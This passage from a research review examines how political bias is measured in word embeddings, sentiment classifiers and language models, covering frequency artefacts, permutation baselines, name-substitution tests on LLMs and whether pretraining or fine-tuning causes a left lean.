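A political correlation of 0.2 would be unremarkable if a third of the arbitrary axes gave correlations above 0.2, but it would be strong evidence that politics and sentiment are linked if only one in a thousand did. The word pairs that define the arbitrary axes have to be drawn at random, because keeping only pairs that seemed equally pleasant would make the political axis look more unusual than it is.

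Lists of names allow a simpler version. A researcher could pool the 20 liberal and 20 conservative personalities, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of 20, and rebuild the axis each time. This would show whether the liberals and conservatives differ in valence more than random groups of the same people do.

Rozado used his 3,872 axes from pairs of antonyms to find out which qualities align with ideology. He could also have used them for a comparison of this kind, but they would be too demanding as a baseline, since many antonyms, such as *intelligent* and *unintelligent*, are opposites in valence by definition.

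Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, generated data from a model with no bias and found that the usual methods for WEAT and a similar measure, MAC, easily gave results like the published ones. They attribute the false confidence in such results to small samples and to averaging. WEAT treats a word's average similarity to the attribute words as a single observation, which hides how much the similarities vary.

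Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which estimates associations at several levels, from single words to whole groups, and reports the uncertainty of each. They applied it to published word lists for religion, gender and race and to neutral control words, and found that the associations were more complicated than single scores suggest. They did not test political words. Rozado's main test avoids the small samples by using thousands of sentiment words, but it also averages the words in each pole.

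That averaging matters because there are far fewer pole words than sentiment words. A test on 3,623 sentiment words can show that one particular axis is linked to sentiment, but not that other words for the same political groups would give the same result. Rozado's random removal of pole words partly tests whether the result depends on the choice of pole words.

Permutation tests, which reshuffle the words between the poles, account for this variation but need long word lists. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) tested how strongly occupations were associated with eight female and eight male words. After correction for multiple tests, only the two occupations with the strongest female associations were significant. The problem can be worse with political labels. Rozado and al-Gharbi's party axis has three words in each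 pole, and six words can be assigned to the two poles in only 20 ways. The original assignment and the one that swaps the poles give equally large results, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

### Word frequency

Word frequency can also produce an association. The study of American metropolitan areas by van Loon and colleagues is the clearest warning of this. They trained a shared word2vec embedding on tweets from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each of 214 areas. In each resulting embedding, they measured how much closer names typical of Black Americans were to unpleasant words than names typical of white Americans were.

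An area's score correlated at 0.23 with its residents' average result on the Implicit Association Test for race. Controlling for poverty, education, population and region barely changed the figure (0.22). Controlling only for the share of Black names among the names in the test reduced it to 0.06, which was no longer significant. The scores' links with four other measures, including racial resentment and residential segregation, also lost significance.

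In the original correlations, areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment in surveys had lower anti-Black scores, the opposite of what one would expect. However, the loss of significance doesn't prove that there is no association. The figure for segregation shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12, and 214 areas are too few to rule out a small effect.

Van Loon and colleagues attribute the test's high scores in some areas to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words, regardless of what people write about the people who have it. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, so the test gives a high score there.

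Experiments with artificial text suggest that word frequency alone can produce an association score. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia, which removes every real association but leaves word frequencies unchanged. Frequent words still scored as male in both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words scored as female in GloVe. Male words are themselves more common in the text, where *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times.

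In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of a single pole word. They randomly deleted sentences containing *he* until it occurred only about 10,000 times, while *she* still occurred more than 3 million times. The remaining sentences used *he* in the same way as before, but the scores changed greatly. In GloVe, *war* and *battle* became more female than *hostess*. In fastText, all words leaned female. Changing the frequency of *european* relative to *african*, or of *poor* relative to *rich*, had similar effects.

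### What frequency could do to political words

These findings may not apply to *conservative* and *liberal*. The largest distortions appeared when one pole word was hundreds of times as common as the other, and these two labels are unlikely to differ that much in frequency. The difference could be larger for rare labels such as *leftwinger*, or for politicians' names.

The effect also depends on the program. In fastText, all words moved roughly equally along the axis, and an equal shift doesn't affect Rozado's rank correlation. GloVe, which produced four of his seven embeddings, is more of a concern because frequent words moved towards the more common pole and rare words towards the less common one. Since positive words are more frequent on average, they would drift towards whichever political label is more common.

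Word frequency could create part of the link between liberals and positive words if *liberals* is more common than *conservatives* in the training text, or hide part of that link if *conservatives* is more common. For example, if the sentiment labels correlate at 0.15 with word frequency, and word frequency correlates at 0.5 with position on the political axis, frequency alone would produce a correlation of about 0.075 (0.15 × 0.5) between the labels and position on the axis. That is more than a third of a measured correlation of 0.2.

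A researcher would first have to count how often the words in each pole occur. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing poles with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the frequencies match. The researcher could also repeat the test among sentiment words of similar frequency, to see whether positive words still lie further towards the liberal end. If the embedding's training text is available, the most direct check is to shuffle the whole text, retrain and measure the association again, because any association that remains comes from frequency. Rozado and al-Gharbi's shuffling within windows of ten words cannot isolate the effect of frequency, because it leaves most neighbouring words near each other.

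Comparisons between news outlets also need to control for frequency. Frequency could explain why the association changes sign between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets only if each group mentions its own side more often. If outlets instead write more about their opponents, frequency would make the difference that Rozado and al-Gharbi measured smaller than the real one. The 47 outlets in their study would be enough for a regression like van Loon and colleagues', with the relative frequency of each side's names as a control.

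### A measure based on counts

A simpler measure avoids some of these problems. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Valentini and colleagues use the difference between two PMI values, which reduces to

log (p(word | A) / p(word | B))

where p(word | A) is the probability of finding the word near the words in set A. In Wikipedia, the score for *nurse* is 1.32, which means that the word is 3.7 times as likely to occur near female words as near male ones.

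The measure's approximate confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of times the word occurs near each set. Suppose that *corrupt* makes up 300 of the 100,000 words found near *conservatives* and 200 of the 100,000 found near *liberals*. It is then 1.5 times as likely to occur near *conservatives* as near *liberals*, with an interval from 1.25 to 1.79. The interval treats every occurrence as independent, so it is too narrow if many of them come from a few articles about one scandal.

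In shuffled text, the PMI scores for gender did not depend clearly on word frequency, though they leaned slightly male throughout. PMI also matched American data on gender about as well as embeddings did. For occupations, the correlation with the actual share of women was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe.

PMI counts only words that occur together, so it cannot link *conservatives* to an insult through shared contexts, as an embedding can. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the word lists must include synonyms, and scores for rare words are noisy. PMI also requires the training text, so it would suit the news outlets but not a ready-made embedding whose text is unavailable.

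### Agreement with surveys

Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, review research for social psychologists and conclude that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. They base this on studies that detected familiar social biases and tracked how they changed over time. A comparison with survey answers suggests that bias is harder to estimate for political labels.

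Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 people to rate words for 57 kinds of people, among them *conservative*, *liberal*, *Democrat* and *Republican*. The ratings covered 17 dimensions, including good or bad, powerful or powerless, age, gender and race. Joseph and Morgan then used several established methods to place the same words on matching axes in 12 public embeddings, and compared the results with these ratings and with three earlier sets of survey data.

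Across all these combinations, the embeddings and the surveys correlated at only 0.32 on average. Agreement depended more on the dimension than on the method, and was much better for gender than for race, and better for goodness than for how active a group seemed. Nine of the 12 embeddings gave the highest correlation on at least one dimension.

With the best method for each dimension, the embeddings correctly ordered about 75% of the word pairs that the survey clearly separated, compared with 50% for guessing. They ranked words with extreme ratings almost perfectly but words near the middle erratically. On perceptions of which groups are Black, for instance, the best method ranked *thug* and *criminal* correctly but not *liberal*.

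Embedding scores for *conservative* and *liberal* are probably poor measures of public opinion about those words. Americans disagree sharply about both, so positive and negative ratings partly cancel out and the averages are likely to be near the middle, where embeddings matched surveys least reliably. The survey's ratings of individual words are also imprecise, because only about 15 people rated each one.

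Disagreement with a survey matters less if the aim is to describe a text. Newspapers may portray a group differently from how the public sees it, and an accurate measure of their text should then differ from the survey results. To describe a text, the researcher needs evidence that the score matches its content.

### Agreement between embedding programs

Spliethöver and colleagues compared four methods on the same articles. They collected 520,798 articles published by 47 American outlets between 2010 and 2021, grouped them using AllSides ratings, and trained separate embeddings on liberal, neutral and conservative articles. The methods were word2vec, a program that reduces the influence of word frequency, and two methods based on BERT, a language model that takes context into account. One of the BERT methods trains the model further on the articles, and the other, called decontextualising,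 averages the vectors BERT gives a word in all its contexts.

The researchers measured associations with gender, ethnicity and religion. Based on psychology research, they expected higher scores in conservative articles than in liberal ones. In the religion scores below, a positive number means that words for Islam have more unpleasant associations than words for Christianity. The quality score is the correlation between word similarity in the embedding trained on liberal articles and human ratings of word similarity.

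| Method | Quality score | Religion, liberal articles | Religion, conservative articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Reduced influence of frequency | 0.55 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| BERT, trained further | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| BERT, averaged over contexts | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The WEAT score for conservative articles ranges from −0.30 to 1.18 depending on the method. Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that exact WEAT values mean little and that researchers should use them only in comparison with a reference. But the comparison between liberal and conservative articles also depends on the method. Two methods gave liberal articles clearly higher scores, and the other two showed almost no difference. The method with the best quality score gave the two groups nearly equal scores on gender, ethnicity and religion.

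These results don't show which method is right, because the expected differences come from studies of liberal and conservative people, and nobody measured them in the articles. The word2vec results deserve little weight because that embedding's quality score was near zero, meaning it had learned almost nothing about word meaning. The researchers suggest that there was too little text, but Rozado and al-Gharbi's outlets averaged a similar number of articles, and word2vec scores for those outlets closely matched the AllSides ratings. Faulty training could also explain the low quality score.

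For political associations, the practical lesson is to repeat the comparison of outlets with a second program.

Newer models can also have the frequency problem. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Wolfe and Caliskan found that, in language models that use context, scores for names typical of ethnic minorities were highly correlated with the names' frequency.

### Agreement with readers

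*Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2025), an experiment published in *Computational Communication Research*, tests most directly whether the score matches what a text conveys. The researchers point out that most earlier evidence for embedding measures is their agreement with outside facts, such as the share of women in an occupation. Agreement with people who read the same text is a different kind of evidence, and it is hard to get because nobody can read a whole collection of articles.

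They therefore made small sets of sentences from German news about Italians, a group the news had portrayed in a balanced way. One set linked Italians indirectly to admiration, one linked them indirectly to fear, and a control set did neither. An indirect link takes two sentences. For example, the first mentions an Italian actor, and the second calls an actor's performance admirable.

They removed every mention of Italians from the full collection, inserted one set of sentences and trained a GloVe embedding. A word's embedding is unstable when the text mentions it only about 300 times, so they repeated the training 100 times for each set. As expected, the median score was highest for the admiration set, lower for the control set and lowest for the fear set.

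Next, 1,937 people each read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rated how the text portrayed Italians. Ratings were most negative for the fear sentences and most positive for the admiration sentences. The set people read explained about 20% of the variation in these ratings, a large effect for such a short text. Contrary to one prediction, the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the control sentences did.

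This is good evidence that an embedding score can track what readers notice, but weaker evidence that readers pick up the indirect links. In one of the example sentences, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, which may sound negative on its own. The experiment also shows only that the three sets are in the right order. It cannot show how large a difference in scores readers would notice.

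Political groups would be a harder test. Müller and colleagues chose Italians partly because they thought established stereotypes would be harder to shift, and they note that readers' political views may affect what they perceive. A researcher could run a political version by removing all mentions of conservatives from a collection of articles, inserting favourable or unfavourable sentences, and asking readers from both parties to rate the result. If Democrats and Republicans rated the same sentences differently, the researcher would have to decide whose ratings the score should match.

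Without such an experiment, the agreement between outlets' scores and their AllSides ratings is the best evidence that the measure works for political words. This agreement supports comparisons between outlets better than it supports the score of any single embedding.

### Checks for a political test

A sound test of political words would need the following checks. Researchers have already run the first four on political words, and the table lists the most closely related work for the others.

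| Check | Studies that have made it |
|---|---|
| Use several sentiment lexicons | Rozado; Rozado and al-Gharbi |
| Compare several political axes | Rozado; Rozado and al-Gharbi |
| Remove pole words at random | Rozado |
| Compare scores with an outside measure | Rozado and al-Gharbi, with AllSides ratings; Joseph and Morgan, with a survey that included four political labels |
| Compare the result with arbitrary axes | Rozado compared it with zero; Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used neutral control words for religion, gender and race |
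| Match or control for word frequency | Van Loon and colleagues, for names; Valentini and colleagues varied it for gender, ethnicity and wealth |
| Train different programs on the same text | Spliethöver and colleagues, for gender, ethnicity and religion |
| Train the embedding several times | Müller and colleagues, for Italians; van Loon and colleagues, for names |
| Ask readers about the same text | Müller and colleagues, for Italians |

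## Changing the politician's name in sentiment classifiers and language models

The link between political words and sentiment matters more if it changes what a program does with a text. Sentiment classifiers, which rate how positive or negative a text is, could be affected because many have taken word vectors as input. Yang and Roberts found such effects in classifiers for Chinese headlines. The most direct check is to change only the politician's name in a sentence and see whether the rating changes. Researchers have since run this check on large language models, which can also rate sentiment.

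### From word vectors to sentiment scores

In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian (2019) built about the simplest sentiment classifier possible. Its input is the static vector of a single word. They trained it on the positive and negative words of the Opinion Lexicon, one of the 17 lists in Rozado's study. They used logistic regression, a standard method that gives the probability that a word is negative:

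p(negative) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

Here x is the word's vector, and w is a vector of weights that training adjusts until the formula separates negative words from positive ones. The researchers then applied the classifier to words for nationalities and religions, which ought to be neutral. If the lexicon is fair, as they assume, any difference between *Mexican* and *Scottish* has to come from the vectors.

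The same formula would apply to political words. If c and l are the vectors for *conservatives* and *liberals*, the two words' values of w · x differ by w · (c − l). The vector c − l is the political axis reversed, and w points from positive words towards negative ones, so this difference depends on much the same alignment as Rozado's correlation. If the difference is 0.5 and *liberals* has a 50% probability of being negative, *conservatives* has a 62% probability.

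A name affects the rating less when it is part of a sentence. If a classifier averages the vectors of all the words in a text, the gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.025 in a 20-word sentence, which is enough to move a probability from 50% to 50.6%. That would change the rating only of a borderline sentence, but over many thousands of sentences the errors would all favour the same side.

To compare embeddings, Sweeney and Najafian divide each group's probability by the total for all groups and measure how far the resulting shares are from equal. For nationalities, this measure was 0.62 with GloVe vectors, 0.19 with word2vec trained on Google News, and 0.01 with ConceptNet, which combines such vectors with curated knowledge. The choice of vectors can therefore make a large difference even when the classifier and its training words stay the same. However, because the measure uses only the ratios between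 groups, it treats probabilities of 6% and 3% as being as unequal as 60% and 30%, although the first pair would rarely affect a rating. Sweeney and Najafian did not test any political words.

### Changing only the name

A classifier may give lower ratings to news about conservatives because the news really is more negative. Changing only the name in a sentence rules out this explanation. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) gives the example "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". The sentence praises X, whoever X is. If the rating changes with the name, the classifier is using information from outside the sentence.

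The sentences must make equal sense with any politician's name, so Elbouanani and colleagues rejected those that mention a unique office, such as director of the International Monetary Fund, or an event that only one politician could have attended. These decisions take judgement, and some are debatable. For example, they accepted a sentence in which someone recommends that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, with Mussolini as the name to replace. The sentence is absurd with a present-day politician in his place, and it is hard to say what the right rating would be.

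### A Polish sentiment model

Plisiecki and colleagues tested their own model for rating emotion in Polish political texts. They had taken an existing Polish language model and trained it further on about 8,000 social media texts, mostly tweets, that psychology students had rated. On new texts, the model's valence ratings correlated at 0.87 with the students', which is good by the usual standard.

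The researchers gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. For names alone, the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Party explained about 49% of the variance, and party and gender together explained 66.5%. The regressions leave out two politicians whom the training texts never mentioned, and only two of the politicians are women. With 22 names, part of the explained variance is due to chance. If neither party nor gender made a difference, party would still explain about 19% of the variance on average, and the two together about 24%.

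The table shows how many points higher each group's politicians scored, after adjusting for gender, than politicians from United Right, the right-wing coalition then in government. The last column gives results for a second version of the model, trained without the texts that mention these politicians.

| Party or coalition | Position | Names alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences | Names alone, second version |
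|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Left | Left | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Civic Coalition | Centre | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Third Way | Centre-right | 5.7 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| United Right | Right, in government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confederation | Right to far right | 6.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

United Right scored lowest in every column, but the scores do not fall steadily from left to right. Confederation is further right than United Right, yet it scored about six points higher on names alone, slightly above the centre and well above the left. Confederation's exact place is uncertain because its estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points.

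The name made less difference in political sentences, where the other words carry more emotion. The pattern was also more regular, with all four opposition groups between 2.3 and 2.7 points above the government.

### The annotators and the training texts

To find the source of the gap, Plisiecki and colleagues removed all 459 texts that mentioned any of the 24 politicians, less than 6% of the training set, and trained the second version on the rest. The share of variance explained by party and gender fell from 66.5% to 42.1% for names alone, from 52.0% to 22.4% in neutral sentences, and from 66.2% to 10.4% in political sentences, where it was no more than expected by chance. Most of the change came from the government side. The predicted score for a man from United Right rose from 45.4 to 49.5, while the score for a man from Civic Coalition stayed at about 51.

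Half of the politicians had appeared in eight texts or fewer, so a handful of examples may be enough to shift a name's score. This also makes pruning the training data a difficult remedy, because developers would have to know in advance which names matter, and pruning misses related texts. The training set still contained tweets about the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of United Right's best-known politician. Plisiecki and colleagues do not recommend pruning.

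They think the annotators' political views are the most likely cause. A student who dislikes the government may rate a tweet slightly lower because it names a minister, and the model learns from that rating. They cite research on a similar effect, in which people coding political texts were more likely to read a sentence as favouring immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party.

Their own evidence for this is indirect. Fifteen of the 20 annotators later answered two questions about politics. All 15 agreed that gay people should be free to live as they choose. Five agreed that the government should reduce income differences, five disagreed and five neither agreed nor disagreed. Such views would suggest a high score for New Left and a low one for Confederation, but on names alone New Left scored second lowest and Confederation highest. Dislike of the government would fit the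 scores better, but the questionnaire had no question about parties.

Removing the texts cannot show whether the annotators were biased, because it removes the tweets together with their ratings. If tweets about United Right were more hostile than the others, a model trained on fair ratings would also give its politicians low scores. Plisiecki and colleagues reject this explanation because the average rating of the texts mentioning a politician did not account for the score of the politician's name. But the same annotators produced those ratings, so if they had marked down texts about the government, the averages should show that too. The result therefore also counts against the researchers' own explanation, that the annotators were biased. A cleaner test would have annotators rate the same texts with the names hidden and then train a new model on those ratings.

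### A test with 1,319 politicians

Elbouanani and colleagues ran the name test on a far larger scale with seven language models, including Llama 3, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. The models performed target-oriented sentiment classification, which means they rated the attitude towards a named person rather than the mood of the whole sentence. The researchers took 450 sentences from European news, a third each positive, neutral and negative towards the person named. They made a male and a female version of each sentence and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians from across the political spectrum. They ran the test in six languages, which gave nearly 25 million ratings.

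Left, centre-left and centrist politicians got more positive ratings than average, and right-wing and far-right politicians got more negative ones. The gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They were also wider in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family, even though larger models tend to be more accurate at the task.

In Llama 3's larger version, far-left names scored significantly lower than left-wing ones in English and French, and about the same as centre-right ones, so scores did not simply fall from left to right. This may be because both extremes include dictators. Adolf Hitler (−0.81) and Heinrich Himmler (−0.55) had some of the lowest averages, but Joseph Stalin (−0.34) scored below Marine Le Pen (−0.28) and Donald Trump (−0.23). When Elbouanani and colleagues grouped politicians by the similarity of their ratings, the main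 division seemed to be between liberal democrats and people with authoritarian tendencies. Part of the far right's low average may therefore reflect dictators and their associates, not conservative opinions.

GPT-4o-mini is a partial exception. In Arabic, far-right names scored significantly higher than right-wing ones. The published English figures show the same pattern, but they are identical to the Chinese figures, so one of the two sets is probably a copying mistake.

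The prompt, which included nine example sentences with the correct ratings, may also have contributed. In one example, candidates try to win over voters who had backed Le Pen's ideas, and the rating is negative towards her although the wording is mild. This could teach a model to rate far-right politicians negatively in neutral sentences. This is less worrying given the same group's later work, in which prompts without examples gave results in the same direction, only slightly weaker.

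### How inconsistent the ratings are

To measure how much the name matters overall, Elbouanani and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of answers is. For one sentence, let p be the share of names that receive a given rating. The entropy is

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the ratings that occur)

H is 0 when every name receives the same rating. With three possible ratings, it is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A model's inconsistency is the average of H over all sentences.

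Suppose a model rates three sentences with the names of two left-wing and two right-wing politicians.

| Sentence | Left-wing A | Left-wing B | Right-wing C | Right-wing D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | 0 |
| 2 | Neutral | Neutral | Negative | Negative | 1 |
| 3 | Neutral | Negative | Neutral | Negative | 1 |

The inconsistency is 2/3, or 0.67. Sentences 2 and 3 contribute equally, though only sentence 2 shows a political pattern. Entropy therefore measures how unreliable the ratings are, and the averages by political group are still needed to show which side gains. All 42 combinations of model and language in the study had an inconsistency above zero.

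### Replacing real names with fictional ones

Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician to suit the person's gender, birth year and country. Replacing the real names with these made the ratings more consistent, slightly improved accuracy in most cases, and largely removed the differences between political groups. Small differences remained. Women's names averaged 0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored somewhat lower. The lowest-rated fictional names scored −0.06, compared with −0.23 for Trump.

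The gaps between political groups therefore come mostly from what the models have learned about particular people. This includes their politics and any crimes, scandals or wars connected with them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ideology.

Unlike pruning, replacing names needs no retraining and works with a model that the user cannot change. But the user has to find every name in the text, and "the former president" or a party label can still identify the person. Replacement also removes information that a reader may need, and it does not change how the model treats political topics.

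### Tests in 2026

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) extended the test to 984 politicians and 16 downloadable models in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. The four tasks were to judge sentiment, politicians' leadership, the intent behind their policies and possible misconduct. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences in which the wording alone determines the right answer. The scores use the probability a model assigns to each answer, which can reveal a preference even when the final answer stays the same.

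Left-wing to centrist politicians averaged 0.040, and right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052. Scores are measured in standard deviations among politicians named in the same sentence, so a politician's political side typically shifts the score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap between women, who averaged 0.075, and men, who averaged −0.019, was about as large. On leadership, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than the rest. Some individuals were much further from average, including Donald Trump at −0.87 and Joe Biden at 0.37.

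The audit left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because testing them on this scale would have cost too much. The models it covered, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families, are no longer the strongest available. Newer versions of Qwen showed slightly larger deviations than older ones of the same size, so these results give little sign that the effect was fading.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests newer systems with a related design, but it changes politically contested terms in a question instead of names, and measures the model's position instead of sentiment. The wording shifted the answers in all 20 comparisons of models and answer formats. Three closed models shifted in the same direction as the open ones, though they shifted less in free-text answers. The answers mimicked the slant of the user's vocabulary. A model could do this without favouring either side, so the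 result shows sensitivity to political words but is weak evidence of how the model would rate a named politician.

### Feelings about Democrats and Republicans

The name tests compare the parties' politicians. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) compared the party labels themselves, for both people and models. They used an existing experiment in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cue words, and a version in which Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku did the same. They built a network from each set of answers, linking words to their associations.

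They then simulated how a thought spreads through the network. The word *democrat* starts with a fixed amount of activation and passes half of it to its neighbours, which pass on half of theirs, and so on. After many steps, the researchers recorded how much activation had reached each of nearly 1,000 words for an emotion such as fear. They then repeated this starting from *republican*.

The human network linked words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness more strongly to Republicans, and words for trust more strongly to Democrats. Llama 3 had the opposite pattern for all eight emotions in the study. Mistral linked all eight more strongly to Republicans, including joy and trust, though not all of these differences were significant. Haiku was close to neutral, but its network had only about a fifth as many links as the human one, which may be why it showed little difference between the parties.

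Before comparing the words, Abramski and colleagues had to correct for some words having more links than others, and the results above depend on which correction they used. One common correction gave those results. Another made the human network link every emotion, including both joy and sadness, more strongly to Republicans. They chose the first because its results agreed better with a theory in which joy and sadness are opposites. That is a reasonable argument, but it means they chose the method partly for its results.

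Llama 3 rated right-wing politicians lower in the name tests, but here it linked negative emotions to Democrats. The two tests use different words and give the model different tasks, so a political lean in one is a poor predictor of the lean in the other.

### Training text and fine-tuning

Developers of language models first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers and on people's or other models' judgements of which answers are better. Either stage could teach a model to treat politicians or parties differently.

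Several findings suggest that political bias comes from fine-tuning, the second stage of training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises research in which base models often took fairly neutral political positions and fine-tuned ones leaned further left. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models from the United States, France and China with their fine-tuned versions, using multiple-choice questions in three languages. The study concerns countries rather than parties, and it concludes that fine-tuning introduces geopolitical bias, which the language of the question can amplify.

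Questionnaires are unreliable for comparing base models with fine-tuned ones, because base models follow instructions badly. If a base model leans left by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 but answers at random 70% of the time, it will appear to lean by only 0.15. Fine-tuning that only improved its ability to answer questions would then seem to have created most of the lean.

Ceron and colleagues found evidence for the first stage in OLMo 3, a model for which they had access to every stage. Its policy positions leaned the same way before and after fine-tuning. Their correlation with the positions in the training data was 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after the first round of fine-tuning. On five of eight issues, positions were stronger in the texts for that round than in the original training text, so fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing lean.

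In the 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, which is more direct evidence about names, base models also gave right-wing politicians lower scores than left-wing ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether fine-tuning widens or narrows this gap, but right-wing politicians scored lower both before and after it. The original training text is therefore the likelier source of the gap for politicians' names. Fine-tuning may matter more for answers to policy questions, and the rated texts used for further training clearly matter in a purpose-built classifier like the Polish one.

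Fine-tuning may also change a model's answers more than its internal workings. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction for party identity in the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. This direction is a modern counterpart of the political axis in a word embedding, but researchers can also push the model along it to change what it writes. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts but kept its internal partisan structure. A test of the model's stated opinions could miss such a structure, though a name test might still detect it.

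### Whether a left lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that fine-tuning for good behaviour must produce a left lean. Developers want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. He says harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are concerns that liberals stress. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines do not mention. Honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. He cites research in which training models to be more truthful also moved them to the left. In his view, researchers who treat the lean as a fault are arguing against alignment itself.

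The argument assumes that fine-tuning is the main source of the lean, which the findings on OLMo 3 call into question. It also doesn't show that the lean is inevitable, because developers choose what their guidelines include, and a company could add loyalty or respect for tradition without giving up harmlessness. The point about honesty is stronger, but it covers only questions with a factual answer. Whether taxes should rise is not such a question, and a model can decline to take a side on it without saying anything false.

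*The Neutral Mask* mainly shows that a model can stay neutral. Many studies that found a left lean made models agree or disagree with a list of statements, which leaves no room for a balanced answer. *The Neutral Mask* suggests that the lean may be a product of this format. In its own tests, the model's internal scores were slightly on the Republican side, but its written answers were neutral. The tests covered only one model and 84 prompts, but even one aligned model that stays neutral is evidence against calling a political lean "inevitable".

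Removing the lean may still be difficult. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and said it wanted to remove bias from its own. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models the Political Compass, an agree-or-disagree questionnaire, and all eight leaned left. The Llama 4 model scored −0.917 on economic questions, the same as Llama 3.3, and was somewhat closer to the centre on social questions (−0.612 against −0.814).

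Hagendorff's argument applies least well to tests that change only the politician's name. A model that accepts climate science will disagree with some right-wing politicians about the climate, and he can reasonably call that honesty. But when a sentence says that a politician helped to end a conflict, an honest rating is the same whatever the politician's party, so the standard of honesty he defends counts against a political lean in the ratings.

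## Effects in search and content moderation

Changing a politician's name in a sentence can change how a program rates the sentence's sentiment. Few people see these ratings, but far more use search engines or post on platforms where software helps decide which comments to remove. Search and moderation software can both represent text as vectors, so a link between political words and sentiment could affect which articles people find and which insults a platform allows.

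### Association scores and the behaviour of applications

Researchers often assumed that lowering an embedding's WEAT score would make programs that use the embedding fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with static embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then made versions of each with stronger or weaker gender associations. They used each version to build two applications, a hate speech detector and a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a program whose embedding associates farmers with men may pick the nurse.

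The WEAT score did not reliably predict how unequally the applications treated men and women. For pronouns, the score correlated moderately with unequal treatment when the application used word2vec, but not when it used fastText. Hate-speech detection showed no consistent pattern in English or Spanish, and a Spanish test on migrants gave no clearer result. The choice of embedding program could also reverse the gap between men and women. Before any alteration, the English detector was 10 percentage points more precise on tweets about men than on tweets about women with fastText, but 4 points less precise with word2vec.

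Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that mismatched word lists caused the weak correlations. The WEAT lists covered subjects such as maths and art, while the pronoun test was about occupations. When they took the words from the pronoun test itself, the correlations, which had been between −0.22 and 0.11, rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. But for hate speech, the correlations stayed weak even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet containing a hateful word is not necessarily hate speech, so a detector has to rely on more than the associations of single words.

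A general sentiment lexicon of several thousand words is not tailored to any particular application, so Rozado's correlations between politics and sentiment are probably poor predictors of what a given search engine or moderation system will do.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure of gender bias in language models correlated with bias in an application only when researchers computed both on the same dataset. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses the same measure for a pretrained model and for the tasks it performs, and finds that the model's biases can carry over into those tasks.

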